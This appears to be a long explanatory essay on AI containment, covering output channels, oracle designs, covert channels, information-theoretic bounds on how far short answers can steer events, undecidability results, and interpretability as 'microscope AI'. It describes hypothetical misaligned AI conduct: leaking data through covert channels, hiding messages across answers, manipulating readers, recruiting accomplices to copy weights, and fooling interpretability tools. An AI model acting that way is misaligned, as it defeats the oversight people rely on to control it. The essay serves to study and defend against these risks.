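# Output channels and AI containment: what a system can do, and how safe it is, from no output to a robot body

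## Output channels and the reasons for restricting them

An output channel is any route by which an AI system's computation affects the world outside it. Text on a screen and a motor are both output channels, and so is the heat coming off the processor, even though no designer intended it as one. Developers decide how many channels to build, and some AI safety researchers have hoped to make a powerful system safe by giving it very few. Limiting what a system can affect is called containment, or boxing. It differs from alignment, which works on the system's aims. Tighter containment also reduces what the system can do for its users.

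A comment on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk, sets out this trade-off as a range. It appeared under *Why I don't believe in doom*, a post whose author thought that people on the forum had dismissed boxes too quickly: a system escapes only if the box is poor and the system is powerful enough, and neither is certain. One reader objected that any useful output has to go through a human anyway, and that this is the moment of escape, whatever the box. Another reader replied that it helps to think about output channels instead of boxes, and named four places along the range:

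- No output at all. People learn from the system only by examining its internals, an approach known as microscope AI.
- A binary channel, which gives one of two answers.
- A text box. The commenter's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.
- A robot body.

Capability rises and security falls at each step along the range. The commenter concluded that nobody has found a point on it that does really well on both. In the commenter's view, the text box is definitely unsafe and the binary channel arguably so. Microscope AI might be safe, but the tools for reading a model's internals were nowhere near good enough to make it competitive. The commenter admitted to having no sources at hand, so this verdict still needs checking. The range is also coarse. Software tools, such as the ability to run code or open network connections, belong somewhere between the text box and the robot, and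 an answer that only a checking program reads has no obvious place.

On the simplest account, one channel is wider than another if it has more bandwidth, that is, if it can carry more information. Information is measured in bits, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The commenter used the name "Oracle AI" for the binary channel. Most of the literature uses it more broadly, for any AI system that affects the world only by answering questions, at whatever length. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) similarly describes an oracle as influencing the world only through its user. The paper also records a weaker sense, in which an oracle is a component that a larger system queries about one subject. Its example of a primitive oracle for mathematics is computer algebra programs, which solve equations and work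 out integrals.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts the oracle with two other "castes" of AI, the genie and the sovereign. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. If a town needed a bridge, an oracle would supply the drawings, and a genie would build the bridge and stop. A sovereign in charge of the town's transport would decide for itself whether and where to build one.

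The genie looks like a sensible compromise. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might be easier to make safe than a sovereign because it can ask its user questions before and during the task, and because a bounded task does not require it to be as powerful as possible. Bostrom adds that a genie could describe its planned actions before taking them. The reading-group summary questions how much such a preview would help. A large outcome is complicated, so the genie has to summarize, and it can highlight only the features it already suspects the user will dislike. If it is wrong about the user's values and does not know where, the preview will leave out the features the user most needs to see.

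The castes also overlap. An oracle is in practice a genie if its user carries out every instruction it gives, and a genie can serve as an oracle when ordered to answer questions. Bostrom concludes that the castes could ultimately do much the same things and differ in how people would try to control them. Their order of safety is also less clear than it seems, because the safety of a system that waits for commands depends heavily on the person giving them.

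One reader in the same discussion compared pocket calculators and search engines to oracles, industrial robots to genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars to sovereigns. A trading system acts on its own through a very narrow channel, a stream of buy and sell orders. How independently a system acts is therefore separate from how wide its channel is, and a narrow channel does not make a system an oracle.

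*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the longer paper *Thinking inside the box* by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, gives two reasons to build an oracle while conceding that it would not be safe. The system could manipulate the people who read its answers, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off. The first reason is that a good box removes the physical means of escape and leaves persuasion as the main worry, which the paper already counts as an achievement. The second is that libertarians, communists and religious groups could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately, but each would want to put different values into an autonomous AI before calling it safe.

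I think this second argument is right about the box and too quick about the answers.

 Several accurate answers to the same question can lead a reader to do quite different things, and choosing among them brings values back in.

### Misalignment, misuse and mistakes

Restricting output helps with some dangers much more than others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies dangers by who, if anyone, has bad intent.

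In misalignment, the adversary is the system itself, which pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system whose confident answers survive human scrutiny even though it has information showing that they are wrong. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. A mistake involves no adversary. For example, an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal) might run a power grid and cause a blackout by overloading a line, because it lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

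These dangers can combine. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, off the developer's computers. Shah and colleagues also describe structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems. Limiting one system's output would do little to reduce those risks.

Containment is best suited to preventing harm from misalignment, because a limit on what a system can affect applies whatever the system's aims are. Misuse is harder to prevent this way. Bostrom points out that people can misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended, and limiting it to short answers protects against a malicious user only if the user's plan requires a long answer. For misuse, Shah and colleagues rely more on controlling who can access dangerous capabilities and monitoring what users do with them.

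Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that reliably does what people want will also do it for people with terrible aims. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Containment has an advantage here because narrowing a system's output does not make it more obedient.

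A narrow channel limits the damage that a system's mistakes can do directly, but a bare "yes" gives the reader no reasoning to check. Mistakes can also start with the request. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* describes the old genie stories as being about the gap between the wish as stated and the wish as intended, and even a well-meaning system can follow the stated request and miss the intended one. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works when nobody is trying to defeat it. They suggest testing, deployment in stages, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes.

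### The confinement problem

Computer security researchers studied a version of the containment problem long before AI safety researchers did. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program that somebody else owns. The customer can see wrong results if the program does its job badly, but will generally see no sign if it passes the data to its owner. Lampson asked how to run any program so that it can send information only to its caller.

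Total isolation, in which a program keeps no memory between uses and calls no other program, would be enough to prevent leaks. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even innocuous-looking operating system services can leak information. The note therefore sorts possible leaks by the kind of channel they use. Storage channels are storage that the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are those the program has a proper reason to use, such as the bill for its services, a copy of which has to reach the owner. Even a bill in a strictly limited format can carry a few bits, or a few tens of bits, of the customer's data. Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on a shared computer.

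*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined an AI version of the confinement problem. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives a text terminal as an example of a legitimate channel. He calls long-term, secure confinement of AI unlikely, but hopes that confinement will give researchers some time.

Lampson wanted to protect the program's caller, and put no limit on what the program may tell the caller. In the AI version of the problem, the person reading an oracle's answer is also at risk. A perfect solution to Lampson's problem would close every route except the answer itself, which could still mislead or persuade the reader. Limits on answer length are meant to reduce this remaining risk.

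Limits on an output channel work only if the other channels are closed. An oracle that may answer only yes or no releases at most one bit per question if the answer is its only output. If it also has an unintended channel, the limit still applies to the answer but does not cap the total information released. An unintended signal does little harm if nothing outside responds to it, but then the developers have to be sure that nothing does. Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

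Closing the known ones is difficult too. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little penalty, but that closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit it. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, later gave figures for such limits. It treats more than 100 bits per second as high, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. That standard was for computers holding classified files. It would be far too loose for a yes-or-no oracle, since one bit per second adds up to 86,400 bits a day, as much information as 86,400 answers.

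Practical containers have also had more ordinary security flaws. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) looked at the major products for walling a program off from the rest of a computer and found that all of them had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years. Disconnecting the machine from the internet does not stop a system from tampering with the tests, the monitoring or the hardware inside the laboratory. Babcock and colleagues see containment as a way to test and develop systems that will eventually be safe for other reasons. They also worry that if a container is too awkward to use, a frustrated researcher may break something critical to security to get on with the work.

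### Properties other than bandwidth

Even with every unintended route closed, bandwidth is only one property of a channel. Simple commands to a robot arm can carry less information than a conversation in a text box, yet the LessWrong commenter put the robot at the far end of the range. That placement seems right, so it must depend on something other than the number of bits.

What a system can do depends partly on who or what receives its output. A "yes" on an engineer's screen is advice that the engineer can ignore, but the same "yes" sent straight to a floodgate's motor opens the gate.

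It also matters whether anyone can undo the effect. If a system wrongly turns down a thermostat, somebody can turn it up again, but if it burns out a transmission line, reversing the command does not repair the damage.

Output channels also differ in speed. A recommendation to sell shares can wait until a person reviews it, but a trading program's order may go through before anyone sees it, so a person probably cannot stop it. The reader who classed trading systems as sovereigns put the cost of their failures at hundreds of millions of dollars. Another reader replied, fairly, that everything looks bad if you measure only the failures, and that the old trading pits often failed too. Neither point affects whether a person has time to intervene.

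Even a narrow channel can carry a lot of information if it is used often enough. One yes-or-no answer can convey one of two messages, while twenty can convey one of about a million. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that each further answer gives the system another opportunity to pass on a secret message. It also notes that somewhat longer answers may reduce the need for follow-up questions, so a very tight limit on each answer can backfire if users ask more questions. Limiting the length of answers therefore requires limiting the number of questions as well.

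## How far a message of a given length can steer events

The total length of a system's answers limits how far they can steer events. If a system may send k bits in all, its message is one of 2^k possibilities. The system can make any event, good or bad, at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if k fair coin tosses determined the message.

### Proof of the bound

1. Suppose the system sends a certain message, and the event then happens with probability p.
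2. With the coin in charge, the same message goes out with probability 1/2^k.
3. Whoever receives that message reacts as before, so the event again follows with probability p. This case alone contributes p/2^k to the event's probability under random answers.
4. The coin's other possible messages may also lead to the event, which can only add to the total. If r is the event's probability under random answers, then r is at least p/2^k, and so p is at most 2^k × r.

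Even if a system chooses its message using information that nobody else has, the four steps still apply to each situation it might be in, and therefore to the average over all of them. The proof does not depend on how intelligent the system is.

Suppose a railway dispatcher asks a system which of two tracks to use. Each track has a one-in-a-million chance of a landslide, and landslides never block both. Choosing by coin flip would wreck the train one time in a million. A hostile system that can see the landslides could raise the risk to at most two in a million, because the rest of the time both tracks are clear.

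This protection weakens quickly as messages get longer. A ten-bit message raises the ceiling on the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about one in a thousand, and a nineteen-bit message raises it to about 52 percent. After twenty yes-or-no answers, the factor is 1,048,576, so the bound no longer rules out a probability of 100 percent. The harm may still be unlikely, since perhaps no sequence of answers would cause it.

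The value of k has to cover everything the receiver can tell apart. If a system that answers yes or no can also refuse to answer, the refusal is a third message. If it can also choose which second of an hour to send its yes or no in, it has 7,201 possible messages, counting the refusal, or nearly 13 bits.

### The same limit on help and harm

Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 candidate compounds, exactly one of which cures a disease. A random pick finds the cure with probability 1 in 1,024. Ten bits are just enough to identify any compound on the list, so a system that knows the right one can raise that probability to 1 with a ten-bit message. Without the message, the laboratory might have to test nearly all the compounds.

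Now suppose that one of the other compounds is a slow poison that the laboratory's tests would miss. The chance of picking it at random is 1 in 1,024, but the same ten bits can make the laboratory certain to pick it. Shortening the answer to nine bits would cap the chance of picking the poison at one half, but it would do the same for the cure. The bound applies equally to helpful and harmful events because the proof doesn't depend on what the event is.

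Safety therefore has to depend on which answers the system can choose from. Removing the poison from the list would remove the danger and keep the cure available, but the laboratory does not know which compound is the poison. It could restrict the list to drugs that patients already take safely for other illnesses, though the cure may not be among them.

### Losing optimization over a distance

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proved a related theorem about what happens as a system's effects spread outwards. It concerns bits of optimization, which measure how far a system shifts the probabilities of outcomes away from a stated baseline. For example, suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box. After the box is tipped on its side and shaken, the marble is equally likely to be in any of the 4 slots on the lower side. The number of possibilities has halved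 twice, so this counts as two bits of optimization.

When the probabilities are uneven, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence) between the new distribution P and the baseline distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

To calculate KL divergence, we divide each outcome's new probability by its baseline probability, take the base-2 logarithm, and average the results using the new probabilities as weights. Each of the marble's four remaining slots went from a probability of 1/16 to 1/4, a ratio of 4. The base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the KL divergence is 2 bits. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical.

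Wentworth's theorem is that the number of bits of optimization cannot rise as effects travel away from the system. M₀ is the system's output, and M₁ is the thing it affects directly, such as what a reader does next. D(M₀) is the divergence between the output's actual and baseline distributions, and D(M₁) is the same quantity for M₁. The proof uses the chain rule for KL divergence, by which the divergence for two variables together equals the divergence for one of them plus the average divergence left in the other when the first is held fixed. Wentworth applies the rule to M₀ and M₁ in both orders.

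- Starting with the output, D(M₀, M₁) = D(M₀) + D(M₁ given M₀). The reader responds to a given output in the same way whoever produced it, so the last term is zero, and the total is simply D(M₀).
- Starting with the reader's action, D(M₀, M₁) = D(M₁) + D(M₀ given M₁). The last term cannot be negative, so the total is at least D(M₁).

Therefore, D(M₁) is at most D(M₀). The same argument applies to the next step, from the reader's action to its consequences, and to every later step. Information theorists already knew this inequality as a relative of the second law of thermodynamics.

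Both this theorem and the coin argument hold only if the output being counted includes any covert channels.

If the baseline is random answers, the system can make a k-bit message at most 2^k times as likely, so D(M₀) is at most k. By Wentworth's theorem, the system then performs at most k bits of optimization on anything further away. As in the coin argument, it can therefore make an event certain only if the event already had a probability of at least 1/2^k.

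The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for events that fall short of certainty, though, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose a twenty-bit channel has one message, out of about a million, that causes a disaster. If the system sends that message 6.8 percent of the time and otherwise answers at random, its output scores only about one bit of optimization, yet the chance of disaster rises from one in a million to nearly 7 percent. A one-bit channel could at most have doubled that chance. A developer worried about rare disasters should therefore cap the length of the message, since a low optimization score can still allow them to become much more likely.

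### Random answers or silence

Random answers are a strange baseline to compare a system with. Take a video game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second. An hour's play amounts to 36 million bits, so anything a player can bring about for certain has at least a 1 in 2^36,000,000 chance under random button-pressing. But when the player walks away, the game receives no input. If no input is the baseline, every key press has a baseline probability of zero, the KL divergence is infinite, and the bound excludes nothing.

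Wentworth accepted that the theorem does not determine where the baseline should come from. The inequality holds for any baseline, but it is informative only if the baseline gives the system's actual outputs a reasonable probability. One suggested baseline for the game was a player who acts on habit, modelled from the key sequences players commonly type.

For an oracle, the objection matters because silence may be much safer than a random answer. Suppose an engineer asks which of two valves to open, and opening either one would flood the plant. Following the system's answer is no more dangerous than following a random one, so the system is well within the one-bit bound, yet the plant would have stayed dry if nobody had asked. The 2^k bound covers only the added danger of letting the system choose the answer. The danger of acting on any answer from the list is already in r, which the developers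 have to estimate separately.

A similar problem arises if a short message starts something powerful. For example, a few lines of code sent to a remote server might be enough to start a superintelligent system that remakes the world. In the extreme case, the system is already installed and needs only a yes to start, so choosing the answer by coin flip would start it half the time. Answering yes with certainty only doubles that probability, and both theorems still hold.

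Wentworth replied to the example that the sender cannot choose what the new system will aim at without sending more bits. This is a fair defence of the theorem as a measure of steering, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a superintelligence with aims that nobody chose could be just as dangerous. Someone had already built and installed the system, so a one-bit answer was enough to release it. A bound on steering therefore does not limit how large the consequences can be.

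### How a little knowledge can unlock a large effect

Wentworth also asked how much further a system can steer events if it can observe more of the world first. In the simplest case, a hidden coin shows 0 or 1, the system picks 0 or 1, and the outcome depends on whether the two match. A system that cannot see the coin has no influence, because the outcome is fifty-fifty whatever it picks, but one that sees the coin controls the outcome completely. Here one bit of observation adds one bit of optimization, and Wentworth conjectured that it could never add more.

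A password-protected channel is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a channel delivers a message of up to a million bits, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A system that does not know the password has a 1 in 2^50 chance of guessing it, so on average it transmits about a billionth of a bit per attempt. Once it learns the password, it can transmit the full million bits. Learning 50 bits therefore multiplies its influence by about 2^50, while the conjecture allows an increase of only 50 bits.

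This does not break the 2^k bound, because the password is part of the output and random answers would occasionally include it. Limiting the length of the answer still offers protection if the limit is low enough. If the system can pass only ten bits of the password to an accomplice, the accomplice has to guess the other forty, and succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. Fifty yes-or-no answers could spell out the whole password.

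One reader thought the example was something of a cheat. Somebody has to build a lock before a password can open it, and most of the world is not set up so that a short formula has enormous effects. A thief who learns a bank password also needs to know a great deal about how banks work. But there are examples in science too. Chemists who already have the rest of the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer and explosives, might need only the name of a catalyst, and seven bits are enough to name any chemical element.

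The password example gives developers a reason to restrict what a system can learn as well as what it can send. Two systems with identical output channels can differ greatly in what they can do, and a few bits of input may account for the difference.

### Programs that nobody can certify as harmless

The limits above apply to any program, so using them does not require examining the program. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) ask whether people could inspect a program and establish that running it will not harm anyone. They conclude that no general procedure can do this, and that total containment is therefore impossible in principle.

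Their proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always determine correctly whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Suppose a procedure called Harm could always determine correctly whether a program would harm people. To find out whether some program T stops on input I, someone could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. The new program would harm people only if T stops, so applying Harm to it would show whether T stops. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

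Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any program on any input and that its programming language includes an explicit operation that harms people.

The proof shows that no single procedure can determine whether every program is safe, but people may still be able to establish the safety of a particular program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines, but accepts that it might still be very hard to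 predict in practice.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that many individual programs are predictable, and that approximate checks could make errors rare without eliminating them. In a 2016 preprint of the paper, they also noted that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but they doubted that the same practical confidence would carry over to superintelligence.

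Later papers disagree about how far the result extends. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes a broader version based on Rice's theorem, which covers non-trivial properties of what programs compute. Fox finds that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a trait such as being contained or moral, so deciding this is not necessarily impossible. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can check an arbitrary model for alignment, and proposes building the guarantee into the system's architecture, partly by requiring that the system always stop after a finite number of steps.

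*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) examines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides which may run. If the rule is that a program must never perform a forbidden action, the gatekeeper can eventually catch every violation by running the program and watching. But no sound set of checkable rules can clear every safe program. One example program searches for an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but certifying it as safe would require proving the conjecture.

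A time limit makes every program checkable, although in the worst case the gatekeeper has to run the program for nearly the full time allowed. Simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficult cases are adversarial rather than typical. This should reassure people who check ordinary software, but it is less helpful against a misaligned AI, which might write a difficult case on purpose.

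If a program can only give answers from a finite list, its developers don't need to determine whether the program itself is safe. They can run it for a fixed time and pass on its output only if that output is on the list. If the program overruns or produces anything else, the container sends a default answer from the list. Predicting which answer will come out may be extremely hard, but it is unnecessary if every answer is acceptable. The program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof can still run inside this container, but its last line has no harmful operation to carry out.

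Two conditions remain that mathematics alone cannot settle. The container must have no other outputs, and people must correctly judge what would follow from each answer. They could misjudge how an answer would affect patients, valves or readers, but the number of judgements is finite, and changing the program does not increase it.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reaches a compatible result about finite systems. Checking one fixed finite structure is possible in principle, though it may take an impractical amount of computing. No single procedure can check every finite structure, or determine in general whether a safe system will remain safe after modifying itself. Gumbau Mezquita counts boxing among the methods that gain safety by sacrificing something else, such as the system's generality.

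Alfonseca and colleagues object to restrictions for a similar reason. They argue that limiting AI to the kinds of program that people can verify would make it useless against epidemics, poverty and climate change. This objection applies less to a list of answers, which restricts only the output. Inside the container, the system can still run any program on any data it has. But it cannot give an answer that nobody thought to include. A system choosing among 1,024 compounds can identify the best of them, for example, but cannot propose a new molecule.

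## No output channel: learning from a model's internals

In microscope AI, the approach with no output channel, developers train a model to predict some body of data but never deploy it. Researchers then find what the model has learned using interpretability tools, which are methods for working out how a trained network produces its results. People act on that knowledge themselves. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, developed the idea with several colleagues, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger set it out in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019).

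Hubinger contrasts microscope AI with Google Translate, which is useful because of the translations it produces. A microscope would instead let linguists study what the network had learned about language. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and expected more from other uses of interpretability, such as checking a model for faults before release.

### From a trained network to a usable concept

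When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A single activation seldom has a single meaning, because it may rise in response to several unrelated things.

Researchers often separate these meanings with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

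Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activations called a feature, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the use of many features at once, so only a few z values are above zero for any one input. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibodies, the autoencoder turns 320 activations for each amino acid into 10,240 possible features.

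To work out what a feature means, researchers compare inputs on which it is strong with inputs on which it is absent, and propose a label. They then test the label on new inputs. They may also alter the feature and see whether the network's output changes, because a network can contain information that it does not use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information requires great care.

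At this point the researchers have learned something about the network, but to learn about the world they still have to check the concept against data or experiments and then put it into a form people can use.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, though it never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. In one late layer, the activations for positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games, which suggested that there were such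 concepts to find.

AlphaZero plans by searching a tree of possible moves. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines from the same search. They looked for a direction v that scored the preferred line's activations, x⁺, at least as high as a worse line's, x⁻, at every step t:

v · x⁺ₜ ≥ v · x⁻ₜ

They chose the direction that met all these conditions and whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero. This direction is a candidate concept, something the good plan has more of than the bad ones. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something. Other positions that satisfy the same conditions serve as examples of the concept.

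The next two tests eliminated all but fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates. To find out whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the rest because patterns from human games could account for those concepts about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

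Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

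In one puzzle, a grandmaster played the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position.

This is good evidence that a network can contain chess ideas that the best players lack, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned those particular ideas. The AI students had a comparison group that trained on random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters did not. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves. The researchers also never described the concepts to the grandmasters. They used AlphaZero's internals to choose the lessons and its moves to teach them, so the study relied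 on an output channel that a strict microscope would not have.

### New findings in medicine and biology

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is closer to the original proposal. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model of human DNA and the chemical marks on it, which another company, Prima Mente, had used to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Nine sparse-autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the fragments. Based on earlier research, Goodfire had expected Pleiades to rely mainly on methylation, one kind of chemical mark.

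Goodfire then built a simple formula from eleven measurements of fragment length. On an independent group of 25 people it scored 0.78, meaning it would rank a random patient above a random healthy person 78 percent of the time. A formula built the same way from methylation scored 0.55, little better than guessing. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, at 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. Goodfire cautions that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected instead of the disease.

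Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data for many uses. That is generous for a result from 25 people. But the case shows the appeal of a microscope, because a clinic could use the eleven-measurement formula without running Pleiades.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, with data from 41,628 patients. They trained sparse autoencoders on models that process abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory tests, and obtained 4,285 features. They tested each feature against 141 diseases that appeared one to four years after the scan. Of the 604,185 feature-disease pairs, 4,463 passed a strict threshold that allowed for the number of tests, involving 397 features. Without readjustment, 69 percent of these associations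 held up in a separate group of patients and 74 percent at a second site. Among the associations based on scans and reports, 55 percent held up at a third site in another state.

Many of these were rediscoveries, such as a feature for cirrhosis of the liver that predicted liver cancer. To see whether the features added anything, Holland and colleagues had an AI agent collect known markers from 342,647 papers, then compared the ten best features for each disease with the ten best published markers. In new patients, 65 percent of the features' associations held up, against 41 percent of the published markers'. The features' associations were also stronger, though still modest. A typical increase in a feature was associated with 31 percent higher odds of disease, against 16 percent for a published marker. Nearly half of the high-risk features from scans did not appear consistently in the radiologists'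 reports, so they could plausibly be signs that doctors overlook. These are still associations, and some may reflect how hospitals work rather than how diseases develop.

A model can also predict well without containing the knowledge that researchers hope to find. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) points to models that accurately predict the paths of planets but have not learned Newton's mechanics. Even a perfect method for inspecting their internals would not find the law of gravity. In cell biology, according to *AI for Biologists* (2026), simple linear models and even the average of the training data match or beat foundation models at predicting how cells respond to genetic changes. There may be little to learn about those responses from the foundation models' internals.

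### The reader as an output channel

A model can affect the world even if people only study its internals. If doctors start measuring DNA fragments because of what researchers found in Pleiades, the model's computation has changed what happens to patients, with the researchers acting as its output channel. A catalogue of 397 medical concepts carries far more information through this channel than the few bits at which the 2^k bound offers any protection.

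The case for safety therefore depends on who chooses what the reader sees. A misaligned oracle can pick the answer that will steer its reader toward its own goals, whereas researchers using a microscope choose which layer to examine and which features to follow up. Training shaped the network's internals to predict data and did not reward any effect on a later reader. The researchers may still draw a false conclusion, but not because an adversary set out to mislead them.

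Developers can undermine this protection by rewarding a model during training for looking clear or harmless when inspected with their interpretability tools. Training will then favour internals that look right, whether or not the appearance is accurate. Olah and his co-authors warned that a model could end up fooling its developers this way. Training many models and keeping the one that looks best creates a weaker form of the same pressure.

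A capable model might also deceive the tools on its own initiative. To do this, it would need its own goals, some knowledge that people would inspect it, and enough control over its activations or its training to hide one thing and show another. A network trained only on chess positions or CT scans has no obvious way to acquire these. A model trained on a large share of human writing is riskier to study, because that writing includes papers on interpretability.

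A model with no output channel still runs. Activations exist only while a network processes an input, so researchers have to run the model to study them, and developers have to run it during training. Because the model runs, covert channels still need to be closed.

The protection also weakens if another AI system examines the model. *Mechanist* (2026) presents a system that, once a user has specified the goal, picks out relevant features, designs and carries out interventions on a model, and evaluates the results. Hubinger thought AI assistance might let interpretability keep up with models that people can't understand unaided. But people would then be reading a report whose contents the assistant chose. If the assistant is misaligned, the original model's lack of an output channel gives little protection.

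Using a model only as a microscope does not prevent misuse either. Someone could use knowledge of what makes a virus spread to cause harm, whether it came from the model's internals or its output.

### How much of a model people can read

Olah expected models to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because stronger models form cleaner concepts. Beyond that point, he thought, concepts would stay clear-cut but become increasingly alien. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar inside a single network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 percent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy falls to between 50 and 65 percent. People might still be able to learn the unfamiliar concepts in those deeper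 layers, but they would have no ready-made names for them.

Nobody has a good measure of what share of a model's knowledge people can read, and the available figures depend heavily on what counts as reading. *RumiFold* (2026) reports on a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for a protein model. A rule that matched features to entries in a protein database labelled 13.7 percent of them, compared with 1.1 percent for an untrained autoencoder. Some of the unlabelled features may represent biology that the database lacks, which is the kind of discovery that studying a model's internals is meant to produce. Others may represent nothing useful. The autoencoder also failed to capture 9 percent of the variation in the activations, which labelling its features cannot recover.

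By contrast, *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a catalogue that describes all 16,384 features of another protein model. GPT-5 agents wrote the descriptions, so readers depend on a language model's account of what each feature does.

A label can also be accurate only some of the time. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, linked one feature to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. When *LAMBDA* tested that feature on new genomes, it picked out prophages clearly in some and gave noisy signals in others. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while an ordinary classifier built on the same model scored 0.680. Barez and colleagues list other problems with sparse autoencoders, including duplicate features and features that change when researchers repeat the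 training from a different random start.

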